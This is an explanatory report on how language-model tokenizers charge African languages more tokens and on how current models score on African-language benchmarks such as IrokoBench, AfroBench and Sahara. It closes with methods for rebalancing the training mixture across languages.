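Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so Yoruba is more expensive to use if a tokenizer splits it into more tokens than the equivalent English. The extra tokens also take longer to process. How finely a tokenizer splits a language depends largely on how much of that language its builders included in the text they used to create its vocabulary.

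### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by joining pieces of text that often occur side by side:

1. The program starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte, so that it can represent any text in any script.
2. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample.
3. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and replaces the pair wherever it occurs.
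4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the size the builder chose, about 200,000 for recent OpenAI models.

To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order.

Suppose a sample contains *water* 50,000 times and *maji*, the Swahili word for water, 20 times. Turning *water* into one token takes four joins, each of a pair that occurs at least 50,000 times. For *maji*, the program will probably join *m* and *a* early because of English words like *make*, and may add *j* because of *major*. But *maj* and *i* occur together only 20 times. If the vocabulary fills up when the most frequent remaining pair occurs 500 times, *maji* stays in two pieces.

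Swahili has the advantage of sharing an alphabet with English. Each Amharic character takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a byte-level tokenizer needs two merges to form one character before it can start building words.

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) give some odd results of this process in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", but uses three for the common Japanese character meaning "to say" and six for the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why".

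### Fertility and the length of the same text

A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it uses per word. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured the fertility of GPT-4's tokenizer as 1.23 in English, 3.14 in Yoruba and 11.92 in Amharic.

Fertility is an awkward basis for comparing costs because some languages express more in a single word than others. Petrov and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the tokens in translations of the same text. They used 2,000 FLORES sentences in 200 languages and divided each language's token count by the English one. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the ratio ranged from about 1.5 for Portuguese to 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. This was the first broad measurement of its kind, though Ahia, Kumar and colleagues reached similar conclusions about prices in 22 languages at about the same time, in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*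 (2023).

FLORES sentences average 21 words, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Combining that with the English fertility and the ratios from Petrov and colleagues gives the approximate length of one average sentence and its translations:

| Language | Tokens relative to English | Tokens in an average sentence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 26 |
| Swahili | 1.95 | 50 |
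| Hausa | 2.00 | 52 |
| Zulu | 2.20 | 57 |
| Yoruba | 2.96 | 77 |
| Amharic | 7.68 | 199 |

English needs relatively few tokens even with tokenizers made for other languages. A German tokenizer needed 1.35 times as many tokens for English as for German, but 1.75 times as many for Luxembourgish, which is much closer to German. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to the English that appears in documents in other languages.

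### The penalty in 20 African languages

Somide's study of African languages is the most detailed. It covers 20 languages in three scripts: Latin, Ethiopic (used for Amharic and Tigrinya) and N'Ko, an alphabet for the Manding languages of West Africa. Somide measured 19 of the languages on the FLORES translations and the other, Nigerian Pidgin, on news text. The table gives each language's fertility divided by English fertility. The average is for the 19 FLORES languages.

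| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Average | Hausa | Yoruba | Zulu | Amharic | N'Ko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 262,000 | 2.38 | 1.51 | 2.07 | 2.59 | 2.47 | 8.73 |
| Llama 4 | 200,000 | 2.46 | 1.51 | 2.15 | 2.58 | 3.05 | 8.86 |
| BLOOM | 250,000 | 2.59 | 1.54 | 1.36 | 2.31 | 6.37 | 8.75 |
| Qwen 3 | 152,000 | 2.63 | 1.69 | 2.34 | 2.87 | 5.16 | 5.96 |
| GPT-5 | 200,000 | 2.70 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 7.36 | 8.92 |
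| Aya Expanse | 255,000 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 2.26 | 2.70 | 8.06 | 8.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,000 | 3.04 | 1.69 | 2.45 | 2.87 | 7.61 | 8.87 |
| Mistral Tekken | 131,000 | 3.18 | 1.65 | 2.39 | 2.76 | 9.47 | 8.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 3.27 | 1.72 | 2.35 | 2.87 | 9.67 | 8.82 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 3.31 | 1.74 | 2.55 | 2.90 | 9.68 | 8.82 |

OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, the eleventh entry in the study, split text into tokens exactly as GPT-5 does. Somide left Claude and Gemini out of the main comparison because their makers don't publish the tokenizer vocabularies.

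Every African language had a ratio above 1 with every tokenizer. The lowest was 1.29, for Swahili with BLOOM. On the news text, Nigerian Pidgin, whose vocabulary is largely English, had a ratio of only 1.03 with GPT-5's tokenizer.

The averages depend heavily on Amharic, Tigrinya and N'Ko. Gemma 4 has the best average because it handles Ethiopic script well, but it does worse than GPT-5 on Latin-script languages (1.99 against 1.79, excluding Afrikaans). Someone who relied on the average to choose a model for a Hausa or Zulu service would therefore choose badly.

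Somide reports a correlation of 0.9998 between these ratios and those from a second dataset, SIB-200, but this is weak confirmation because SIB-200 reuses FLORES sentences. The news text is a better check and gave a correlation of 0.998 over 12 languages, although Yoruba's ratio rose from 1.85 to 2.05.

A more serious problem is that Somide treats the ratio of two languages' fertilities (tokens per word) as the ratio of tokens needed for the same content. The two ratios are equal only if the text has the same number of words in both languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Amharic has 9.68 times the fertility of English but needs only 7.68 times as many tokens for the same text, so the Amharic version must have about 21% fewer words. The Yoruba version must have about 16% more. Word counts don't depend on the tokenizer, so the same correction should work for other tokenizers. For BLOOM, it gives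 token ratios of 5.05 for Amharic and 1.24 for Swahili, and Petrov and colleagues measured 5.07 and 1.24.

### Price, context and speed

With this correction, GPT-5's tokenizer uses about 2.15 times as many tokens for a Yoruba text as for the same text in English, and 5.85 times as many for Amharic. For a document that is 10,000 words long in English, Somide assumes prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and a context window (the most text a model can handle at once) of 128,000 tokens.

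| | English | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the document | 12,200 | 26,200 | 71,200 |
| Price for the model to read it | 3.0 cents | 6.5 cents | 17.8 cents |
| Price for the model to write it | 12 cents | 26 cents | 71 cents |
| Tokens left in the window | 115,800 | 101,800 | 56,800 |
| Room left, in English words of content | 95,000 | 39,000 | 8,000 |

The last row has the largest gap. The Amharic document takes up more of the window than the English one, and so does any text that follows it, such as the user's questions or a second document. An English user could add nine more documents of the same length, but an Amharic user couldn't add one. A larger window would help both users, but it would still hold about a sixth as much content in Amharic as in English.

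Somide calculates that a service handling a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 out, would pay about $183,000 a year in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic. Correcting for word counts changes the bill to roughly $393,000 for Yoruba and $1.07 million for Amharic. Buyers also pay in dollars, and the price of a dollar in Nigerian naira rose by about half between January 2024 and June 2026.

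A model writes one token at a time, so an Amharic reply should take nearly six times as long as the same reply in English. Somide inferred such delays from token counts and didn't time any model. Reading is less affected because a model can process many input tokens at once. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that only reads text, Shan had nearly 19 times as many tokens as English but took almost twice as long to process.

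Lundin, Zhang and colleagues say in *The Token Tax* (2026) that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training, because a model compares every token in a text with every other. That estimate is probably too high, because developers usually train on chunks of fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many chunks and roughly twice the cost.

A company could reduce the price gap by charging by a fairer measure than tokens, but replies would be just as slow and the context window would hold just as little text.

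### Whether more tokens make a model worse

Lundin and colleagues compared fertility with accuracy on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages. They fitted a line for each of ten models in each of five subjects. All 50 lines slope downward, so accuracy tended to be lower in languages with higher fertility. But only 12 slopes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, none of them for GPT-4o. Somide measured an average of 8.97 tokens per Amharic word for GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. At that fertility, the GPT-4o line for geography would predict an accuracy below zero, so the two teams must have counted words or tokens differently.

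Somide found a correlation of only 0.04 between fertility and GPT-4o's average accuracy on three African benchmarks in 15 languages. Amharic, which had by far the highest fertility, scored 59.3%, while Wolof scored 37.0% with only 1.5 times the fertility of English. MADLAD-400 contains less than a hundredth as much text in Wolof as in Amharic, so the amount of text seems to explain the gap between these two languages much better than fertility does.

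As Lundin and colleagues acknowledge, comparisons between languages can't separate the effects of a worse vocabulary from those of less training, because a language with little text tends to get both. A comparison of languages within one model therefore doesn't support Somide's conclusion that builders can choose a tokenizer on cost without worrying about quality. Moving an Amharic service from GPT-5 to Gemma 4 changes the whole model, and only a test in Amharic would show which is better.

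Experiments that change only the tokenizer are more informative, but the models are tiny. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, trained models with at most 2 million parameters to find names and dates in Amharic and Hausa news. They ran the main comparisons twice, with separate code and training set-ups. Whether splitting words into more tokens helped or hurt depended on the language and the version of the experiment. The choice of tokens evidently mattered as well as their number. In one version, a tokenizer built around Amharic's consonant roots used 2.89 tokens per word and scored 25.9 out of 100, while an ordinary one used 1.62 and scored 16.7.

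Low fertility does not guarantee a good model. Of the eleven tokenizers, BLOOM's splits African languages in the Latin script into the fewest tokens, yet in the Goldfish comparison BLOOM often predicted text worse than a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. High fertility can lower quality when a document no longer fits in the context window. For short questions, there is little evidence that it lowers quality much beyond the effect of scarce training text.

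### Newer vocabularies and byte-level models

The gap has narrowed unevenly since 2023. The table gives tokens relative to English for the same text. Petrov and colleagues measured the GPT-4 figures, and the rest are Somide's ratios corrected for word counts.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.95 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| Hausa | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.73 |
| Zulu | 2.20 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
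| Yoruba | 2.96 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| Amharic | 7.68 | 5.85 | 1.96 |

Gemma 4's tokenizer now handles Amharic no worse than Zulu, but GPT-5's still needs nearly six times as many tokens for Amharic as for English. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) describes GPT-5's tokenizer as the one in OpenAI's current models.

A larger vocabulary helps a language only if the tokenizer's training sample contains enough of it. Llama 4 and GPT-5 have vocabularies of about the same size, but Llama 4 uses less than half as many tokens per Amharic word. For N'Ko, nearly all the tokenizers average about 10.87 tokens per word, whatever their size, presumably because their vocabularies contain almost no N'Ko and they fall back on single bytes. Qwen 3 averages 7.47, though it has one of the smaller vocabularies. When the sample includes a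 language, vocabulary size matters a good deal. In *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), a standard tokenizer trained on 101 languages used 57% more tokens for Amharic than for Afrikaans with a vocabulary of 16,000, and 19% more with 256,000.

Byte-level models treat every byte as a token, so their ratios are byte premiums. For ByT5, a Google model of this kind, Petrov and colleagues found ratios of 1.05 for Swahili and 1.72 for Amharic. These look much fairer mainly because English text takes more tokens. The first sentence of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights takes 63 tokens in English instead of about 15. In Amharic it takes 114, more than the roughly 90 expected from GPT-5's tokenizer.

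Developers could also give smaller languages a larger share of a fixed vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues calculated that removing two-thirds of GPT-4's vocabulary would make English text only about 10% longer in tokens, since the rarest tokens save very little. Arimbur and colleagues, at the start-up Havon AI, tried something similar by training a tokenizer with as many tokens as GPT-4o's, but letting some of them span several words, such as "of the". It needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for 161 of 204 languages, including English, but 21% more for German and 15% more for Russian. When they trained a later version on extra text in the languages where it still trailed, it overtook GPT-4o's tokenizer in 33 more languages but fell behind in 8 others. They haven't trained a language model with either tokenizer, so these results cover token counts but not model quality.

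Their sample included 120 million characters of English and only 2 million for each of the smaller languages. MADLAD-400 has more than a hundred times that much Yoruba. That is enough text to build a decent Yoruba vocabulary for a tokenizer, though the shortage still limits what a model can learn.

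## Benchmark results of released models in African and other low-resource languages

Researchers use benchmarks to test whether a released model can, for example, answer a question in Hausa or translate a letter into Igbo. They give many models the same questions and check the answers. Most of the published scores for African languages come from three collections, IrokoBench, AfroBench and Sahara.

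### IrokoBench

Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, took questions from three English test sets and had professional translators put them into 16 African languages. Most translators worked from English, but those for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French. A coordinator for each language corrected the results. There are three tests:

- **AfriMMLU** has 500 exam questions with four options each, on elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and general facts. Guessing gives 25%.
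- **AfriMGSM** has 250 school maths problems told as short stories. The model must produce the right number, so guessing gives about zero.
- **AfriXNLI** has 600 pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives 33%.

Of the 16 general-purpose models tested, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 59.0% in the African languages, 78.1% in French and 86.9% in English. The best model with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 2 27B, averaged 76.3% in English but only 37.1% in the African languages. The table gives GPT-4o's score in each language, ordered by the amount of text the language has in MADLAD-400.

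| Language | Characters in MADLAD-400 | Exam questions | Maths problems | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 trillion | 87.4 | 84.0 | 89.2 |
| Swahili | 2.4 billion | 77.4 | 78.8 | 71.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 749 million | 64.2 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| Hausa | 630 million | 67.2 | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| Amharic | 509 million | 59.8 | 57.6 | 71.8 |
| Xhosa | 287 million | 70.2 | 52.4 | 72.0 |
| Shona | 266 million | 67.6 | 58.4 | 71.3 |
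| Zulu | 257 million | 68.2 | 57.2 | 67.5 |
| Igbo | 251 million | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.2 |
| Yoruba | 239 million | 61.2 | 62.0 | 64.5 |
| Southern Sotho | 227 million | 67.4 | 60.8 | 71.8 |
| Oromo | 88 million | 61.0 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Luganda | 48 million | 52.8 | 51.6 | 69.8 |
| Ewe | 33 million | 33.6 | 8.8 | 45.0 |
| Twi | 25 million | 43.2 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Lingala | 22 million | 61.0 | 51.2 | 32.7 |
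| Wolof | 5 million | 37.8 | 28.0 | 52.7 |

Scores differ more among the African languages than between Swahili and English. GPT-4o solved nearly as many maths problems in Swahili as in English, but it solved fewer than one in ten in Ewe.

The table's GPT-4o score of 32.7% on the Lingala sentence pairs is almost certainly wrong. It is no better than guessing, although GPT-4o answered 61% of the Lingala exam questions correctly. Every other model that Adelani and colleagues tested also scored close to chance on these pairs, and translating the pairs into English didn't help. The most likely explanation is a fault in the Lingala test, such as answers attached to the wrong pairs. The score misled Somide, who averaged GPT-4o's results on the three tests and listed Lingala among the languages on which models do badly for lack of training data. Without the sentence pairs, GPT-4o's Lingala average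 in his figures would rise from 45% to 51%.

Small differences in the table mean little. On a test of 250 questions, a score of around 60% has a margin of error of about six points, so GPT-4o may be no better at maths in Hausa than in Yoruba. In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller models on random samples of AfriXNLI pairs and found that scores were very unstable with fewer than about 300 pairs. They also concluded that small samples make models look better than they are, notably in Yoruba. This is unlikely to be true in general, because a random sample is as likely to be too hard as too easy. They may have got this result because they drew too few samples.

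The scores also somewhat overstate the models' typical performance, because Adelani and colleagues tried up to five wordings of the instructions for each model and reported the best score. On the exam questions, GPT-4o averaged 54.8% over the five wordings and 60.0% with the best one.

### AfroBench and Sahara

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) pools 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages, and has since added newer models. It includes IrokoBench and datasets for tweet sentiment, hate speech, news summarisation and translation. One dataset, created for the benchmark, tests whether models can restore missing accents and tone marks in languages such as Yoruba. GPT-4o averaged 59.6 overall and Gemma 2 27B 47.7. On tasks with training data, specialised models trained on that data beat general-purpose ones by about 11 points.

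Although the datasets cover 64 languages in total, about 60% of those languages appear in fewer than five datasets. Many of the datasets also share sentences, because two widely used tests, one of topic classification and one of reading comprehension, are built on FLORES. A bad FLORES translation can therefore lower a language's score on FLORES and both of these tests.

The Sahara benchmark covers by far the most languages. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) assembled it in *Where Are We?* from 30 public datasets in 517 African languages. Only 45 of the languages have more than one dataset; Amharic has 11, Yoruba ten and Hausa nine. For the 472 languages with only one, the only test is whether a model can name the language of a text, and GPT-4o, the best model at this, was right 21% of the time. Most of the models did best in Swahili, and several also did well in Afrikaans, which IrokoBench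 leaves out.

Sahara and IrokoBench share their maths problems, but GPT-4o solved 52.6% of them in IrokoBench (Adelani and colleagues) and only 17.0% in Sahara (Adebara and colleagues). The main reason is probably that the IrokoBench team had models work through each problem step by step, while the Sahara team used short, simple instructions. This 35.6-point difference is larger than the gap between English and the average African language in either benchmark's exam scores, so scores from different teams are a poor basis for judging whether models have improved.

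### African languages and other regions

In an October 2026 report, Azime and colleagues compare regions of the world using results from an earlier study of Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. All the tests come from FLORES. The table gives GPT-4o's averages, which weight every language equally.

| Region | Topic of a text | Reading comprehension | Translation into English | Translation from English |
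|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 74.9 | 77.0 | 46.2 | 32.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 82.9 | 80.7 | 52.6 | 42.9 |
| South Asia | 86.7 | 84.7 | 59.6 | 39.2 |
| South-east Asia | 84.5 | 81.7 | 57.6 | 42.1 |
| West and Central Asia | 87.7 | 87.5 | 60.8 | 45.9 |
| East Asia | 86.7 | 85.9 | 57.4 | 32.8 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 88.2 | 87.2 | 66.2 | 56.9 |
| Eastern Europe | 88.0 | 86.2 | 63.9 | 51.1 |

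Africa has the lowest score in every column, and also with the other two models. Gemma 3 scored 25 points lower at identifying topics in African languages than in those of western, northern and southern Europe, while the gap for GPT-4o was 13 points.

The translation scores in the last column use chrF++, which counts the short runs of letters and words that a translation shares with a human one. Chinese and Japanese characters each carry a lot of meaning, so a good translation can differ from the human one in most of its characters. East Asia's score of 32.8 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o writes Chinese about as badly as it writes African languages. Averages that count every language equally give Fon as much weight as Swahili, which has far more speakers, so they understate how well the models work for the average African speaker.

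Azime and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o replied in the language of the question. It usually did for Swahili, but for Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara it often switched to English or refused to answer. The researchers used language-identification software to check the replies, so some replies counted as failures may have been in the right language. Models also tend to behave less safely in low-resource languages, because developers do most of their safety work in English.

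### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The gap shrank quickly between 2023 and 2024. On IrokoBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 42 points lower in African languages than in English, GPT-4 Turbo 32 points lower and GPT-4o 28. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports similar results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that translators put into African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 26.1% in Hausa and 6.1% in Amharic. The small version of GPT-4o got 93.9% in English and improved far more in Hausa (to 58.5%) and Amharic (to 42.7%). The Northern Sotho score rose only from 26.9% to 37.4%, so it fell slightly further behind English. In tests by Ojo and colleagues, the full GPT-4o averaged 85.7% on the African versions.

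Progress after GPT-4o is harder to judge. AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version of AfroBench with seven tasks in 14 African languages, has results for both GPT-4o and its 2025 successor, GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's reading scores below are estimates based on its overall averages.

| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African languages | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a user is asking for | 86.2 | 78.4 | 87.8 | 84.4 |
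| Topic of a text | 89.2 | 83.0 | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Sentence pairs | 89.2 | 66.3 | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension | about 84 | about 70 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Exam questions | 88.0 | 63.1 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Maths problems | 88.8 | 57.3 | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| Translation into the language | 70.2 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 47.3 |
| Average | 85.1 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |

The average gap fell from 19 points to 14, but mostly because the English scores fell. GPT-4.1 scored 17 points lower than GPT-4o on the English exam questions, probably because the scoring program failed to recognise many of its answers. Meta's Llama 4 scored 11.2% on the same questions, well below what guessing would give. The rows with steady English scores are more trustworthy. They show a clear gain in working out what a user wants, but little change in the gaps for translation and sentence pairs.

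Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 can be compared more cleanly because both series include a model with 27 billion parameters. Between these two models, the average score for African languages rose from 43.5 to 52.6, while the English score fell from 80.6 to 79.5. The newer model solved 47.5% of the maths problems in African languages, up from 30.6%, but its score for translation into African languages fell from 39.1 to 33.1. Evidently, the gap with English can narrow without a larger model, and a model can get better at reading a language without getting better at writing it.

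Developers are the main source of results for more recent models. *GPT-5*, an article in the language-industry magazine MultiLingual, describes OpenAI's results in 13 languages on MMLU, the full exam from which AfriMMLU is drawn. The reasoning version of GPT-5 was only marginally better in Swahili and Yoruba than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Anthropic began reporting the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages with its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

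Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, now rates Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on a version of MMLU in 42 languages. It gives each score as a percentage of the same model's score in English. An earlier version of the page used professional translations into 14 languages. For the five older models it covered, Anthropic reported these ranges:

| Language | Lowest of the five models | Highest of the five models |
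|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.7% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% |

Reporting scores as a percentage of the English score makes weak results look better than they are, because a model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly in English, 46.1% of that score is only 32% correct, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Even the best of these models lost about a fifth of its English score in Yoruba and a tenth in Swahili.

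By this measure, Swahili was already about as close to English in 2023. The original GPT-4 scored 78.5% in Swahili and 85.5% in English, a ratio of 92%, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI had translated those questions by machine, which may have kept the wording closer to English and made them easier. The big improvements since 2023 seem to have been in languages such as Hausa and Amharic, which started much lower. None of the results above for named African languages comes from a current model, so it is still unclear how much of the remaining gap the 2026 models have closed.

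### Why the gap depends on the task

GPT-4.1 scored only five points lower on topic classification in African languages than in English, probably because a model can often find the topic of a text from a few names and borrowed words, even if it can't follow the sentences. Small misreadings matter much more when a model has to judge whether two sentences agree or contradict each other, since misreading one negative can reverse the answer.

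GPT-4o correctly answered 55% of the elementary mathematics questions in Ewe on AfriMMLU, but solved only 8.8% of the Ewe word problems on AfriMGSM. Many of the elementary mathematics questions are mostly numbers, and they come with four possible answers. A word problem requires the model to understand a short story and produce the answer itself. In microeconomics, where the questions are in ordinary prose, GPT-4o scored 98% in English, 26% in Ewe and 19% in Wolof.

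To separate the models' ability to read African languages from their ability to reason, Adelani and colleagues machine-translated the questions into English before giving them to the models. The table shows average scores across the African languages.

| Model | Maths, original | Maths, translated into English | Exam, original | Exam, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 28.5 | 46.1 | 39.9 | 48.8 |
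| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6 | 45.6 | 39.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 |

Gemma and Llama evidently failed many problems because of the language rather than the maths. Their scores on the translated problems were still far below the roughly 86% they got on the original English ones, partly because the translation software loses information. Even when the software translated from French, Gemma's maths score was 15 points below its English score. GPT-4o scored higher on the African-language text than on the translation, so it must usually have interpreted these languages more accurately than the software did. In Ewe, however, translation raised GPT-4o's maths score from 8.8% to 23.6%.

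Worked examples can also improve a model's reasoning in a low-resource language. Ojo and colleagues describe a Yoruba problem in which Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five don't grow. GPT-4o answered 30, but after seeing eight worked examples in Yoruba, it subtracted the five and answered 25. Across all the African languages, worked examples raised its maths score from 49.8% to 54.7%.

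Writing is harder for a model than reading, because it has to produce the right word, not just recognise it. Adebara and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in their tests, averaged about 19 on BLEU when translating into English, but only 9 when translating from English and 11 from French. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

The size of that difference is uncertain, because BLEU penalizes errors more heavily in some languages than in others. Zulu uses one word where English uses several, so a single wrong prefix makes BLEU count the whole word as wrong. The character-based chrF++ is fairer to Zulu, but it may be unfair to Amharic, in which a wrong vowel changes the whole character. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash did so much worse at Amharic in translation than in topic classification, a gap that Azime and colleagues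 attribute to tokenization. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) uses a newer measure, SSA-COMET, in which a trained model compares meanings, and cites evidence that it agrees significantly better with human judges for African languages.

None of the three benchmarks tests free writing, such as a letter or an explanation of a medical form. Translation and summaries come closest, but in both the model has a text to work from. A model with good scores on Yoruba exams could well write Yoruba that no native speaker would, and these scores wouldn't reveal it.

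### Scores and the amount of text

Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores correlate with the amount of web text in a language, with rank correlations of 0.85 for topics and 0.64 for translation. The IrokoBench table above gives similar correlations between GPT-4o's scores and the amount of text in MADLAD-400: 0.71 for exam questions and 0.69 for maths, both across 16 languages, and 0.64 for sentence pairs if the faulty Lingala test is left out.

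The correlations depend mostly on the top and bottom of the table. Swahili has the most text and does best on two of the tests, while Ewe, Twi and Wolof have very little and do badly. The nine languages in between have 227 to 749 million characters each, and among them the rank correlation is −0.18 for exam questions and −0.03 for maths. A builder therefore can't use these counts to predict whether GPT-4o will work better in Kinyarwanda or in Xhosa, though nine languages with fairly similar amounts of text are too few to show that the amount of text makes no difference in this range.

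Kazemi and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo know a society's values. They asked the models to answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, as a citizen of a given country and in that country's language. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the country's real average by at least half of that average. Across 21 pairs of countries and languages, a language's share of the world's websites accounted for 72% of the variation in error rates with GPT-4 Turbo and 44% with GPT-4o.

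The drop from 72% to 44% occurred partly because GPT-4o made more errors in large languages, notably American English, so not all of it reflects progress for smaller languages. The definition of an error also distorts the comparison. On a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 is an error if people in a country average 2, but an answer of 5 is not an error if they average 8.

### Other explanations for the pattern

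**Script and related languages.** Amharic has the fourth-largest amount of text of the 16 languages but ranks twelfth on the exam questions. Its script could be the reason, but one language isn't enough to test this. Lingala has less text than Ewe but scores almost twice as high on the exam questions. Lingala is a Bantu language, like Swahili, Zulu and Shona, so a model may be able to apply what it has learned from those languages to Lingala. No relative of Ewe in the table has as much text as those three.

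**Translated questions.** Adebara and colleagues say the translated tests are full of borrowed words and don't reflect how people use the languages. Yoruba has few adjectives, for example, so a translator must often turn an English adjective into a noun or verb, and the original answer may no longer fit. Such flaws make models look worse than they are, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap. GPT-4o lost only four points on exam questions translated into French, compared with 26 on those translated into Yoruba. However, translating into Yoruba was harder, because French has settled terms for microeconomics, while many African schools teach such subjects only in English or French.

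Translated questions also leave out most of what people in Africa know and English speakers don't. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) has 7,500 questions and answers about local culture in 15 languages, all created by native speakers, in text and speech. Models with downloadable weights correctly answered almost none of the open-ended questions about pictures when the question was in an African language or spoken aloud. Its separate tests of language skill also showed significant gaps between English and the African languages, so missing cultural knowledge can't fully explain the poor results.

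The English originals of these tests have been on the web for years, so models may have trained on them. A model that has memorised the answer to an English question may recognise the question in Yoruba, which would make it look better at Yoruba than it is. GPT-4o could also have trained on the Swahili maths problems themselves, which date from 2022, well before the other African versions. If it did, its Swahili score of 78.8% exaggerates the benefit of having more Swahili text.

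**Undisclosed training data.** MADLAD-400 is only a stand-in for what GPT-4o trained on. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) found no clear documentation of which languages GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 or DeepSeek support, or how much text they have in each. If OpenAI had much more private text in Hausa than in Ewe, the correlation with web text would partly reflect that.

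### Benchmarks and the training experiments

Benchmark scores cover much larger models than the training experiments do, and the kinds of task people want help with, but unlike the experiments they can't show cause and effect. Both kinds of evidence indicate that having very little text seriously limits how well models perform in a language.

Results differ on how well a model can do in a language with little web text. The small Goldfish models barely did better than guessing on reading comprehension. GPT-4o answered 61% of exam questions correctly in Yoruba, although the web corpus MADLAD-400 has about 38,000 times as much English as Yoruba. GPT-4o can't have learned microeconomics and international law from Yoruba web pages, which fits Chang and colleagues' suggestion that a large model could learn to reason mostly from English.

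If they are right, a model answering exam questions in a language needs only enough text in that language to understand them. GPT-4o seems to have had enough Oromo text, since it scores about as well in Oromo as in Yoruba even though Oromo has only 88 million characters in MADLAD-400. It seems not to have had enough text in Ewe, Twi or Wolof. Doubling the amount of Wolof text might therefore improve exam scores much more than doubling the amount of Yoruba text. More Yoruba text could still make a model much better at writing Yoruba, which it can't learn from English.

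## What happens when the mixture is rebalanced or text is added

If a shortage of Yoruba text makes a model bad at Yoruba, training it on more Yoruba should make it better. Developers have tried this by repeating the text they have, pooling text from more sources, and producing new text with translation software. The results are evidence about whether adding text helps and whether the shortage was the cause of the problem.

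### Changing the mixture

A builder who samples text in proportion to the supply will train mostly on English. The usual correction is temperature sampling:

q = p^(1/τ) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/τ) over all languages)

Here p is a language's share of the corpus, q is its share of the training text, and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the shares stay as they are, and higher temperatures bring them closer together. Chung and colleagues list temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33 for five multilingual models. A temperature of 3.33 is the same as mT5's rule of raising each share to the power of 0.3.

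Suppose three languages have 1,000, 100 and 1 units of text, and training is limited to 300 units. A temperature of 3.33 raises each count to the power 1/3.33, which gives a ratio of 7.96 to 3.99 to 1. The smallest language therefore gets 1/12.95 of the 300 units, or 23 units. It has only one unit of text, so the model trains on that unit 23 times.

UniMax, the method that Chung and colleagues proposed instead, limits the number of passes directly:

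1. Sort the languages from the smallest corpus to the largest.
2. Divide the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages.
3. If an equal part would mean more than N passes through the smallest remaining corpus, give that language exactly N passes. Otherwise, give it the equal part.
4. Subtract what it got from the budget and go on to the next language.

An equal share is 100 units, which would require 100 passes through the smallest corpus. With N = 4, that language gets only 4 units, and the other two get 148 each from the remaining 296.

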